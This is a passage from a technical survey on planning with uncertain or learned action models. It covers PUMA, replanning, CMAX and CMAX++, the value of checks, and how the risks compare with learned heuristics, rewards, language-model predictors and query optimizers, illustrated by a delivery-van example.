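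### Planning for effects that the first attempt reveals

Sometimes an agent can find out what an action does only by trying it. For example, a strike may have stopped a train, or a door may need a key. Percassi, Saetti and Scala (2026) study this problem, which they call PUMA, in *Planning with Uncertain Action Models*. Each uncertain action has a list of possible effects, exactly one of which is real. The agent sees which one when it first carries out the action, and every later attempt has the same effect.

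A solution is a strategy that chooses each action according to the effects seen so far and reaches the goal whichever effects turn out to be real. Suppose that crossing the ford either takes the van to the customer or leaves it at the riverbank. One solution is to drive to the riverbank and try the crossing, and if it fails, to take the track to the interchange and continue by highway. If a failed crossing could destroy the van, no strategy that tries the ford would be a solution, because one of the possible effects makes the goal unreachable.

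Percassi and colleagues translate such problems into two existing kinds of planning. The first is fully observable non-deterministic planning, in which an action can have a different effect each time. The translation gives each uncertain action a first-attempt version that has several possible effects and records which one occurred. After that, only a version with the recorded effect is available.

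The second translation is into classical planning, where every action has exactly one effect. It makes the planner work through all the cases one after another within a single long plan:

1. The van drives to the riverbank and tries the crossing. The plan continues as if the crossing had worked, and stores the other case, in which the van is still at the riverbank and the crossing is known to fail.
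2. The van is at the customer's address, so a special action closes this case.
3. Another special action restores the stored case. The van takes the track and the highway to the customer, and the plan closes this case too.
4. No stored cases remain, so the problem is solved.

Ten uncertain roads that are each either open or closed give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible action models. But the planner always returns to the most recently stored case, and any one case includes at most one first attempt at each uncertain road, so the planner never has to store more than ten cases at a time. In general, the limit is the sum of (mₐ − 1) over all actions, where mₐ is the number of possible effects of action a.

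The translated problem is therefore only polynomially larger than the original. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. PUMA belongs to the same class. This result concerns only memory, and the plan can still be extremely long because it has to go through every case that can arise.

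The experiments used four sets of synthetic problems and a limit of one hour per run. Standard benchmarks were unsuitable because solving them requires repeating an action until it works, which is pointless if the action's effect never changes. The non-deterministic translation was faster on two sets, the classical translation was faster on a third, and results on the fourth were mixed. Choosing the faster translation for each problem would have solved about 6% more problems than using only the non-deterministic one and about 20% more than using only the classical one. Running times rose steeply where the number of possible models grew exponentially, even though no problem had more than eight uncertain actions or possible effects. The method is therefore probably best reserved for the few actions that are in doubt.

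PUMA also ignores costs and probabilities. Suppose a successful crossing takes 22 minutes. Trying the ford first then takes 15 + 22 = 37 minutes if the ford is passable and 15 + 16 + 25 = 56 if it isn't, compared with 45 by highway, so it saves time on average only if the ford is passable on more than 58% of days. The strategy also covers only the effects that were listed as possible. If the current carries the van to a landing downstream and nobody listed that effect, the strategy has no next action.

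### Monitoring and replanning

Unlisted effects can still appear during execution. After each action, a monitor compares the predicted state with the observed one, and if they differ, the planner makes a new plan from the observed state. This also stops prediction errors from building up. Dogangun and colleagues tested a version of their planner that, after a failed plan, carried out only the first action and planned again from the observed positions. The success rate rose from 60% to 72% on problems made by five actions, and from 82% to 91% on those made by two.

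Errors about facts that no later step needs are harmless and don't require a new plan. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) uses lists of the needed facts to find a point in the old plan from which execution can continue.

Observations can also be wrong. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) notes that models that interpret camera images can change their output sharply from one image to the next. A robot that replanned whenever the observed state differed from the expected one would therefore replan constantly. The paper's system replans only when the plan has become improbable, the next action looks unsafe, or the plan has ended without reaching the goal.

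### How CMAX avoids transitions it has found wrong

Replanning with an uncorrected model can repeat the mistake. If the van is still at the riverbank after a failed crossing and the model still predicts that crossing works, the planner will choose the crossing again. Correcting the model would prevent this, but it may take many observations, and some simulators are too complex to change during execution. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, an algorithm that changes the costs instead of the predictions.

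CMAX keeps a list of transitions whose observed outcome differed from the predicted one. It scales all costs so that none exceeds 1, then gives each listed transition a cost equal to the number of states. A route that avoids listed transitions and visits no state twice can't have a higher total cost than that, so the planner uses a listed transition only if it finds no other route. Suppose the van's state is just its location, one of four places, and no drive takes more than 40 minutes. The penalty is then 4 × 40 = 160 minutes.

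| Action | Predicted location | Observed location | What CMAX does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the riverbank | Riverbank | Riverbank | Keeps the plan, since the ford route still looks fastest |
| Cross the ford | Customer | Riverbank | Raises the cost of the crossing from 22 to 160 minutes and replans |
| Take the track | Interchange | Interchange | Keeps the new plan |
| Take the highway | Customer | Customer | Stops |

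After the failed crossing, the track and highway take 16 + 25 = 41 minutes, and the way back through the depot takes 15 + 45 = 60 minutes. Both are below 160, and the track route is faster, so the planner chooses it. The model still predicts that the crossing leads to the customer, but that prediction no longer affects the choice.

Vemula and colleagues prove that CMAX reaches the goal within |S|² actions, where |S| is the number of states. If each search can examine every state, the limit is |S|(|X| + 1), where X is the set of wrong transitions. With four places and one wrong transition, the limit is 8 actions, and the van needed 4. Both limits require that the initial estimates of the remaining cost are not too high and that the goal can be reached from every state in the real world.

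The proof also assumes that the model always contains a route to the goal that avoids every transition found wrong so far. If floods had closed both the track and the road back to the depot, the crossing would be the only route left, and the van would keep trying it despite the penalty.

When there are too many states to list, CMAX also penalises the same action in similar states. After a failed crossing at a depth of 50 cm, it might penalise crossings at any depth between 45 and 55 cm. The range needs tuning because, in a simulated pushing task, a wide range ruled out useful actions, while with a narrow one the robot had to discover many errors separately.

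On a real PR2 robot, Vemula and colleagues replaced a light wooden block with a dumbbell without changing the model. The arm couldn't lift the dumbbell over an obstacle. After several failed attempts, CMAX moved it around the back, in 36 steps compared with 26 for the light block. With a disabled shoulder joint, the arm still reached its target in 13 steps instead of 10.

In simulation, a robot had to push a cube past obstacles missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 17 for a planner that knew about the obstacles. Two methods that tried to learn corrections to the model succeeded in 3 and 10. Correcting the model worked better on a simple grid where the robot slipped on icy squares. With ice on 40% of the squares, CMAX took 231 steps on average and a planner that updated its model took 219. With ice on 80%, CMAX took 2,869 steps, the planner that updated its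 model took 2,185, and a method that learned entirely from experience took 996. Avoiding the model's errors, as CMAX does, therefore makes most sense when the model is mostly right and hard to correct.

### How CMAX++ uses wrong transitions

CMAX can't learn that a wrongly predicted transition is useful. Suppose the current always carries the van to a landing 5 minutes downstream of the customer. The crossing doesn't lead where the model predicts, so CMAX penalises it and sends every later van by highway, although the ford route takes only 15 + 22 + 5 = 42 minutes.

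Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020), in *CMAX++*, replace the penalty with a value learned from experience. When action a in state s leads to an unexpected state s′, the algorithm stores

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + V(s′),

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action and V(s′) is the estimated remaining cost from s′. For the crossing, this is 22 + 5 = 27 minutes. The search uses this number instead of the model's prediction whenever it considers the crossing again, so it keeps the ford route.

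CMAX++ therefore doesn't need a route that avoids every known error. It assumes that the model is optimistic, meaning that from every state, the model's lowest cost to the goal is no higher than the real one. A model that wrongly treats the ford as passable meets this condition, but one that wrongly treats it as closed may not. Safe action models generally break the assumption because they forbid any action not yet proven safe.

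If the assumption holds, CMAX++ reaches the goal within |S|³ actions every time and settles on a best route after enough repetitions. Its early attempts can be slow because the stored values take time to become accurate. An adaptive version starts by avoiding known errors, as CMAX does, and relies more on the stored values in later repetitions.

A simulated robot had to drive 200 laps of a track with icy patches, and every route out of a patch included a move whose outcome was predicted wrongly. CMAX finished the laps in 2 of 10 cases, and both versions of CMAX++ finished in all 10. In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a heavy object onto a higher table 20 times. CMAX completed all 20 repetitions in 1 of 5 cases. CMAX++ did so in all 5, and its average number of steps fell from 17 to 11. A method that learned corrections from similar past cases also completed every repetition, but it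 needed 41 steps in the first repetition.

### When monitoring is no use

*The action is irreversible.* If the van sinks, the monitor correctly reports that it isn't on the far bank, but replanning can't recover it. Liang and colleagues tested this kind of case with balloons that lift a box to a target height, burst if they touch the ceiling, and can't be retrieved once the robot releases them. The full system solved all five runs. It solved two without its standard method of estimating unknown quantities, and three without explicit handling of uncertainty. All five failures were burst balloons. One of these reduced systems relied on a simulation that predicted 15 mm of clearance, although its earlier predictions had been wrong by more than that. On two more forgiving tasks, the reduced systems solved every run.

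*The error shows up too late.* In another of their tests, a robot had to stop a rolling ball by switching on a fan. Some agents underestimated how long it would take to reach the switch, and the ball rolled off the platform before the fan was on. Similarly, a van driver may not find out that a package is wet until the customer opens it. An extra observation helps if it comes while the driver can still change the plan, so the driver should check the river gauge before leaving the depot and the packages before leaving the riverbank.

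Sometimes only the predicted cost is wrong. If the crossing takes 35 minutes instead of 22, the van still arrives on the far bank as predicted. CMAX treats costs as known, so it detects no error. A monitor that also tracks time will detect the delay, but replanning can then improve only the rest of the trip and later trips.

### Choosing between checks and repair

The choice depends on what a wrong prediction would cost and on when anyone would notice. A builder can go through the doubtful actions in a plan in this order:

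1. If a failure would be irreversible, require an independent check beforehand or choose another route.
2. If the driver would notice the error only after the alternatives are gone, add an observation before that point. If that is impossible, treat the action as irreversible.
3. If the van could recover, work out whether any result of a check would change the plan. If not, skip the check.
4. Otherwise, check only if the expected saving over all the trips that will use the result exceeds the cost of the check. If it doesn't, rely on monitoring and replanning.

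Suppose the ford is passable on 70% of days. Trying it and falling back on the track takes 0.7 × 37 + 0.3 × 56 = 42.7 minutes on average, which beats the 45-minute highway. If the dispatcher knows the river level before the van leaves, the average falls to 0.7 × 37 + 0.3 × 45 = 39.4 minutes. A phone call to the riverbank therefore saves 3.3 minutes on average, minus any delay from making the call. If the ford is passable on 95% of days, the saving before that delay is only about half a minute.

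The check must be much more accurate if a failed crossing destroys the van. Without a check, the van should take the highway. A perfect check would save 5.6 minutes on average. But if the check misses one flood in a hundred, using the ford is worthwhile only if losing a van is less bad than about 32 hours of extra driving.

Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, measured this trade-off on 24 simulated devices. A controller had to find settings that a device would accept, without knowing the exact rules. It could try a setting, run a test, or use a backup that always worked but usually cost more. Testing lowered total costs by 7.8% when a test cost about a thirtieth as much as the backup, and by 0.1% when it cost an eighth as much. When the cost of resetting and preparing the device was included, testing no longer lowered total costs on one-off tasks.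 Over 64 jobs on the same device, up to four tests lowered costs by 5.1%, and the savings had covered the cost of testing after 20 jobs.

These savings came from a controller that gave half its initial weight to a single correction proposed by a language model. The proposed correction was fully right for only 16 of the 48 rules. A failure usually has several possible explanations. For example, a van may have turned back because the water was too high or its load was too heavy. A second controller gave equal weight to every rule consistent with its observations and learned only from ordinary work. Its costs were 1.4% lower than those of the first controller with tests, although that difference could be chance. The second controller used the backup in 571 of 1,536 jobs, compared with 741 for the first controller without tests, so it tried more settings and discovered more of its mistakes.

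## How the risks compare with those of learned parts in other AI systems

Many other AI systems rely on learned parts, and some of their safeguards would work for a planner with a learned action model. The systems differ in what a wrong prediction can do, whether search favours wrong predictions, and what can catch them. In the van's planner, a wrong cost can make the trip slower and a wrong effect can strand the van. The search is more likely to choose a plan when either error makes it look better than it is.

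### Learned heuristics

A learned heuristic predicts only the remaining cost h from a state to the goal. The planner still takes preconditions, effects and costs from the action model, so its plans are valid if that model is correct. A wrong heuristic slows the search and sometimes leads to a suboptimal plan. Even with the true times, a heuristic that is too high at the interchange can make A* return the 50-minute ford route instead of the 45-minute highway. If the heuristic is never more than w times the true remaining cost, the plan's cost is at most w times that of the best plan.

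A* adds up the cost of the returned plan from the action model, so the optimizer's curse does not apply to that cost. If the heuristic h is too low for some state, the search wastes time there and moves on. Marking a solvable state as a dead end is more serious, because the planner then discards that state and may find no plan at all.

A computer can check a proof that a heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write both the heuristic and the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. A heuristic never overestimates if it is zero at every goal state and no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. For a lift, one such heuristic adds 2 for each waiting passenger, who must still board and leave, 1 for each passenger on board, and 1 for each further floor the lift must visit. Each action costs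 1 and lowers this sum by at most 1. The method produced verified heuristics for all 13 test domains. With them, the planner solved 348 of 1,170 tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner.

No such proof is possible for a learned action model. A heuristic is correct if it agrees with the action model, which a computer can inspect in full, but an action model has to agree with the world. For example, whether a van can cross the ford depends on the river. Even the validity proof for safe action models has to assume that the log is accurate and records the facts that matter.

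### Learned policies

A learned policy maps each state directly to an action and is often trained to imitate recorded behaviour. It does not compare predicted outcomes, so it has no tendency to pick overrated ones. Its errors build up because one wrong action can lead to a state missing from the training data, where further errors are more likely.

Suppose a policy chooses the van's next road at each of 40 junctions and is wrong 1% of the time on familiar routes. If a wrong turn didn't make later ones more likely, the van would make 0.4 wrong turns per trip on average. If the policy is wrong half the time after its first mistake, the average rises to 3.8, or 12.9 on a trip with 80 junctions. A symbolic planner can search again from the van's new position if the van leaves its route, and it uses the same driving rules at every junction.

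A policy's errors are also harder to catch in advance because it produces no plan for a dispatcher to read and no predicted state for a monitor to compare with the observed one. Hand-written constraints can still block single actions, such as entering a closed road, but they can't check a whole trip without a plan.

### Learned perception

The planning methods described so far assume that the planner knows the starting state. If a camera system misreads the river gauge and reports low water, the planner returns a plan that would be correct if the water were low. A validator that uses the same reading accepts the plan.

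A planner is more likely to rely on some of these errors than on others. Suppose 50 roads are closed and the camera system misreads each as open 2% of the time, independently of the others. There is a 64% chance that the starting state marks at least one closed road as open, and the planner will use that road if it appears to shorten the route. Misreading an open road as closed can only remove options.

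Replanning doesn't help if the monitor relies on the same perception as the planner. *ViPlan (2025)* describes two ways a symbolic planner gets stuck when a vision-language model judges whether preconditions hold. If the model wrongly judges a precondition to be false, the planner can't use an action it needs, and the error persists at later steps. If the model wrongly judges a precondition to be true, the planner repeatedly attempts an impossible action. CMAX would stop these repeated attempts by raising the cost of the failed action, but only if the system can detect the failure.

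Looking again is often the easiest remedy for uncertain perception. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, attach a confidence to each fact that a neural network reads from an image. When the confidence is too low, a simulated robot looks closer or pushes an obstacle aside before it acts. This raised success rates by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the task. The full system completed 88% to 94% of its stacking tasks, although the facts it read had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.68. Presumably many of the misread facts did not matter to the plan.

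Hand-written rules can catch starting states that contradict themselves. Before each search, LeanPlan checks the assumptions behind its proof. These checks exposed a competition task that listed a floor tile as clear although a robot stood on it. A second robot could therefore have moved onto the same tile.

### Learned rewards

In the van's problem, a person writes the goal. For many robot tasks nobody can write an adequate one, so developers train a reward model on human judgements of which of two recordings shows better behaviour. The planner then searches for actions with a high predicted reward.

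In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how such a search affects the true reward. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 random variations of the policy's intended actions, scores each with the reward model, and carries out the first action of a weighted average of the variations. A harder search gives more weight to the highest-scoring variations. The planner used an exact simulator to predict outcomes, so no errors came from the predicted effects.

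| Task and training data | Policy without search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running), 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper (hopping), 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic comparisons | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human comparisons | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
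| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic comparisons | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The numbers are average true rewards. Harder search lowered them on four of the five tasks but helped on the fifth, opening a window. On Hopper, hard search did worse than the policy even with the true reward, so the reward model did not cause the whole loss there.

The reward model trained on 300 human comparisons predicted 97% of held-out judgements correctly, more than any other, but with hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The policy alone opened it in all 10. Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When they put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but without the 55 close pairs it never did. A planner has to choose between plans of similar quality, and the human judgements did not include those comparisons.

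Accuracy on held-out data did not reveal the problem in other cases either. One drawer model predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true rewards.

Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how far the search can be misled. If the planner divides its choice equally among the k highest-scoring of N plans, the reward model overstates the gain over an average plan by at most

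σ√(N/k − 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors across the N plans. For the single best of 256 plans, this is 16σ. The earlier bound of σ√(2 ln N) gives only 3.3σ, but it assumes that large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. The new bound allows for a single plan that is enormously overrated, such as a route with an unnoticed road closure. Choosing equally among the best 64 plans lowers the limit to 1.7σ, at the price of a smaller possible gain.

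Collecting comparisons from the planner's own attempts helped most. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from such attempts, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five reward models raised the score to 975, above the policy's 898. The safest correction overall was a method that sets the strength of the search from 100 ranked pairs of candidate plans. But on the drawer and plate tasks it earned only 86% to 94% of the policy's reward, so not searching would have been better there.

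A written goal prevents one form of this failure. With the reward model trained on human comparisons, the robot arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the drawer handle. A symbolic planner whose goal is an open drawer would reject a plan that leaves the drawer shut, unless its effect predictor wrongly predicted that the plan would open it.

### Language models as effect predictors

Language models can predict the next state from a description of the current state and an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found about 99% accuracy for single steps in simple, structured text environments. At that accuracy, if errors are independent, a model would predict all thirty steps of a plan correctly only about 74% of the time.

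Prediction is much harder when other people also act. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested language models on the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time when it knew every player's orders, but only 21% when it knew one player's.

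They then let an agent play ten rounds inside the language model, recorded its orders, and replayed them in the real game engine. A game was a success if the agent kept at least as many supply centres, the game's measure of territory, as it started with. When the agent played in the engine from the start, it succeeded in 65% of 500 games.

| Model | Orders the model knows | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the engine |
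|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All players' | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | The agent's only | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-6-Sol | The agent's only | 84% | 40% |

When the other players' orders were unknown, plans succeeded about twice as often in the model as in the engine. The models probably underestimated the damage opponents would do. The replay also widened the gap, because the agent could not change its orders when the real board differed from the predicted one. Replanning after every round would probably recover part of the loss. The optimizer's curse can't explain the gap, because the agent followed a fixed policy and did not compare plans.

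The optimizer's curse appeared in a second experiment, where the agent chose among several sets of orders by their predicted results. Considering more sets increased the real gain when the other players' orders were known, but increased only the predicted gain when they were unknown. A van planner has the same problem if travel times depend on which roads other drivers choose.

A policy trained on a model's predictions may also keep the model's biases after it stops using the model, as Wang and colleagues point out. In Diplomacy, a policy trained on 2,000 games simulated by the language model ended with 0.25 fewer supply centres on average than one trained on 2,000 real games, with a standard error of 0.11.

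Li and colleagues describe an alternative in which the language model writes the rules as PDDL or program code, and an ordinary program then computes each next state. The rules may still be wrong, but they produce the same result every time, and an engineer can read and correct them.

### Language models that propose plans

A language model can also write the whole plan and leave the checking to a separate validator. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) shows why the check is necessary. In its tests, DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, planned routes through two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid. With instructions alone, only 16% of its routes stayed on the grid and avoided walls, and none of those reached the goal. The best existing method tested raised these figures to 59% and 45%. Newer models probably do better, but a language model by itself still can't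 guarantee a valid plan.

Their own method finds the first invalid step in each training plan and adds the correct list of moves available at that point to the instructions. It ignores later steps because the state after an impossible action is undefined. With corrections from 60 training problems, 89% of routes were valid and reached the goal. The same search for the first failing step would help a builder find the faulty rule in a learned action model, but it needs a trusted simulator.

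Language-model planners can tolerate unreliable proposals when the validator's action model is exact, because the validator rejects every bad plan and a wrong proposal only wastes time. If the action model is learned, as it is in the van's planner, its errors can lead the validator to accept a bad plan, and each further proposal is another chance for this to happen.

### Learned query planners in databases

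The most similar systems already in commercial use are database query planners with learned parts. They also search for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and good prediction accuracy doesn't guarantee good plans. But all the plans they compare return the same correct answer, so a wrong prediction wastes only time and computing power. A database can also stop a slow query and start again, but a van can't undo a drive it has already made.

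Even so, *Query Optimization in the Wild (2025)* describes the industry as hesitant to adopt learned query planners. A learned planner can be faster on average and still make individual queries much slower. *RELOAD* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that Balsa, a learned planner, failed to beat PostgreSQL's conventional planner on 15 of 26 test queries. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns (2026)* notes that such slowdowns still hinder adoption, and that commercial databases store earlier plans so they can return to them.

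#### Small changes with tests at Microsoft

Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft*, describe a system that leaves the old planner in place and adjusts it. It works on a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day, more than 60% of which recur in the same form. The old planner has 256 rules, and the system switches only one of them on or off for each kind of job, so engineers can explain and reverse every change. It works in four steps:

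1. A learned model proposes a rule change for a recurring job.
2. The old planner makes a new plan with this change. If the predicted cost is higher than before, the system drops the change.
3. The system runs the job with and without the change, outside normal operation.
4. A second model uses the measured change in data read and written to predict the saving in processing time, which includes time spent reading and writing data. The change goes into use only if this saving is at least 10%.

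The test run is necessary because predicted costs were a poor guide. In a trial with 950 jobs, more than 40% of those with large predicted improvements ran slower. A single test run was also unreliable. More than 40% of the jobs that had improved in one test did worse when Zhang and colleagues repeated them a week later, probably because of the optimizer's curse again. The amount of data read and written varies much less between runs, so the second model relies on it.

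On 70 jobs in a pre-production test, the selected changes cut total processing time by 14.3%. The worst job used 15% more processing time, whereas the worst job in an earlier version, which chose changes at random and did not validate them, used 100% more. But the second model checked only processing time, and about 20% of the jobs took longer to finish, one of them by about 45%. A builder should therefore test every quantity that matters to users. Microsoft switched the system on by default for this group of jobs in November 2021, although only about 5% of distinct jobs typically receive a change.

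#### Returning to the old planner

Another safeguard returns doubtful queries to the old planner. In *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization*, Liu, Giridhara and Sabek (2025) calculate a conformal upper bound on the running time of Balsa's plan. If the bound exceeds a limit, here 2 seconds, PostgreSQL makes the plan instead. Of the 10 queries where this happened, PostgreSQL's plan was faster for 7, saving 22% of their running time, and Balsa's was better for the other 3.

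On a new set of queries, the bounds' coverage fell to about 62%, against a target of 80%. A wider margin restored coverage, but choosing that margin required a sample of the new queries to estimate how much they differed from the old ones.

SQL Server uses a more limited form of learning. After a query runs, it compares the predicted row counts with the actual ones and adjusts the assumptions behind later predictions.

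A delivery firm could combine these methods by keeping the highway as the standard route, using the learned model to propose one change at a time for recurring deliveries, and trying each proposal with a single van. If the model predicts 37 minutes for the ford route instead of 45 for the highway, the 18% saving would pass a 10% threshold. If the trial run then took 50 minutes, the dispatcher would go back to the highway. The firm must also make sure that the trial can't lose the van, a risk that a database doesn't face.

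### What a symbolic planner keeps and loses

| System | What a wrong prediction can do | Does search favour it? | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner with learned costs | Make the plan cost more than necessary | Yes, when a cost is too low | Regret tests and records of actual costs |
| Symbolic planner with learned effects | Make the plan invalid or hide a good one | Yes, when it creates a false shortcut | Independent checks and monitoring |
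| Learned heuristic | Slow the search, raise the plan's cost or hide a solution | No, as far as the plan's cost is concerned | A proof that it never overestimates |
| Learned policy | Lead into unfamiliar states | No | Constraints on single actions |
| Learned perception | Produce a plan for the wrong starting state | Yes, when it creates a false shortcut | Another look, a second sensor or consistency rules |
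| Learned reward | Favour behaviour that fails the task | Yes | Human judgements of the planner's own plans |
| Language model as effect predictor | Make a failing plan look successful | Yes | A game engine or simulator, and replanning |
| Language model as plan proposer | Waste time on rejected plans | Only if the validator makes errors | A validator with a trusted action model |
| Learned query planner | Slow a query without changing its answer | Yes | Test runs, stored plans and the old planner |

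A symbolic planner keeps three advantages when its action model is learned. The first is that people can still read its plans. A dispatcher who sees "cross the ford" in a plan can phone someone at the river to check the ford, even if an opaque network predicted the outcome of crossing it.

Hand-written constraints also still work, but how much they guarantee depends on the facts they use. A rule that no van may use the ford holds whatever the model predicts, but a rule that a van must always have at least 10 litres of fuel left can fail if the model underestimates consumption.

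The builder can also trace an error to an action. If the predicted and observed states first differ after the crossing, the builder knows which prediction to examine. With symbolic rules, the builder can often find the wrong precondition or effect. Tracing is harder when an error stays hidden for several steps, as when a package gets wet and nobody opens it until delivery.

With a learned action model, the planner can guarantee only that its plans are valid and optimal according to the model. Some weaker guarantees remain, because correct hand-written rules or a safe action model can still keep plans valid, and reliable cost bounds limit how much more a plan can cost than the best plan in the model.
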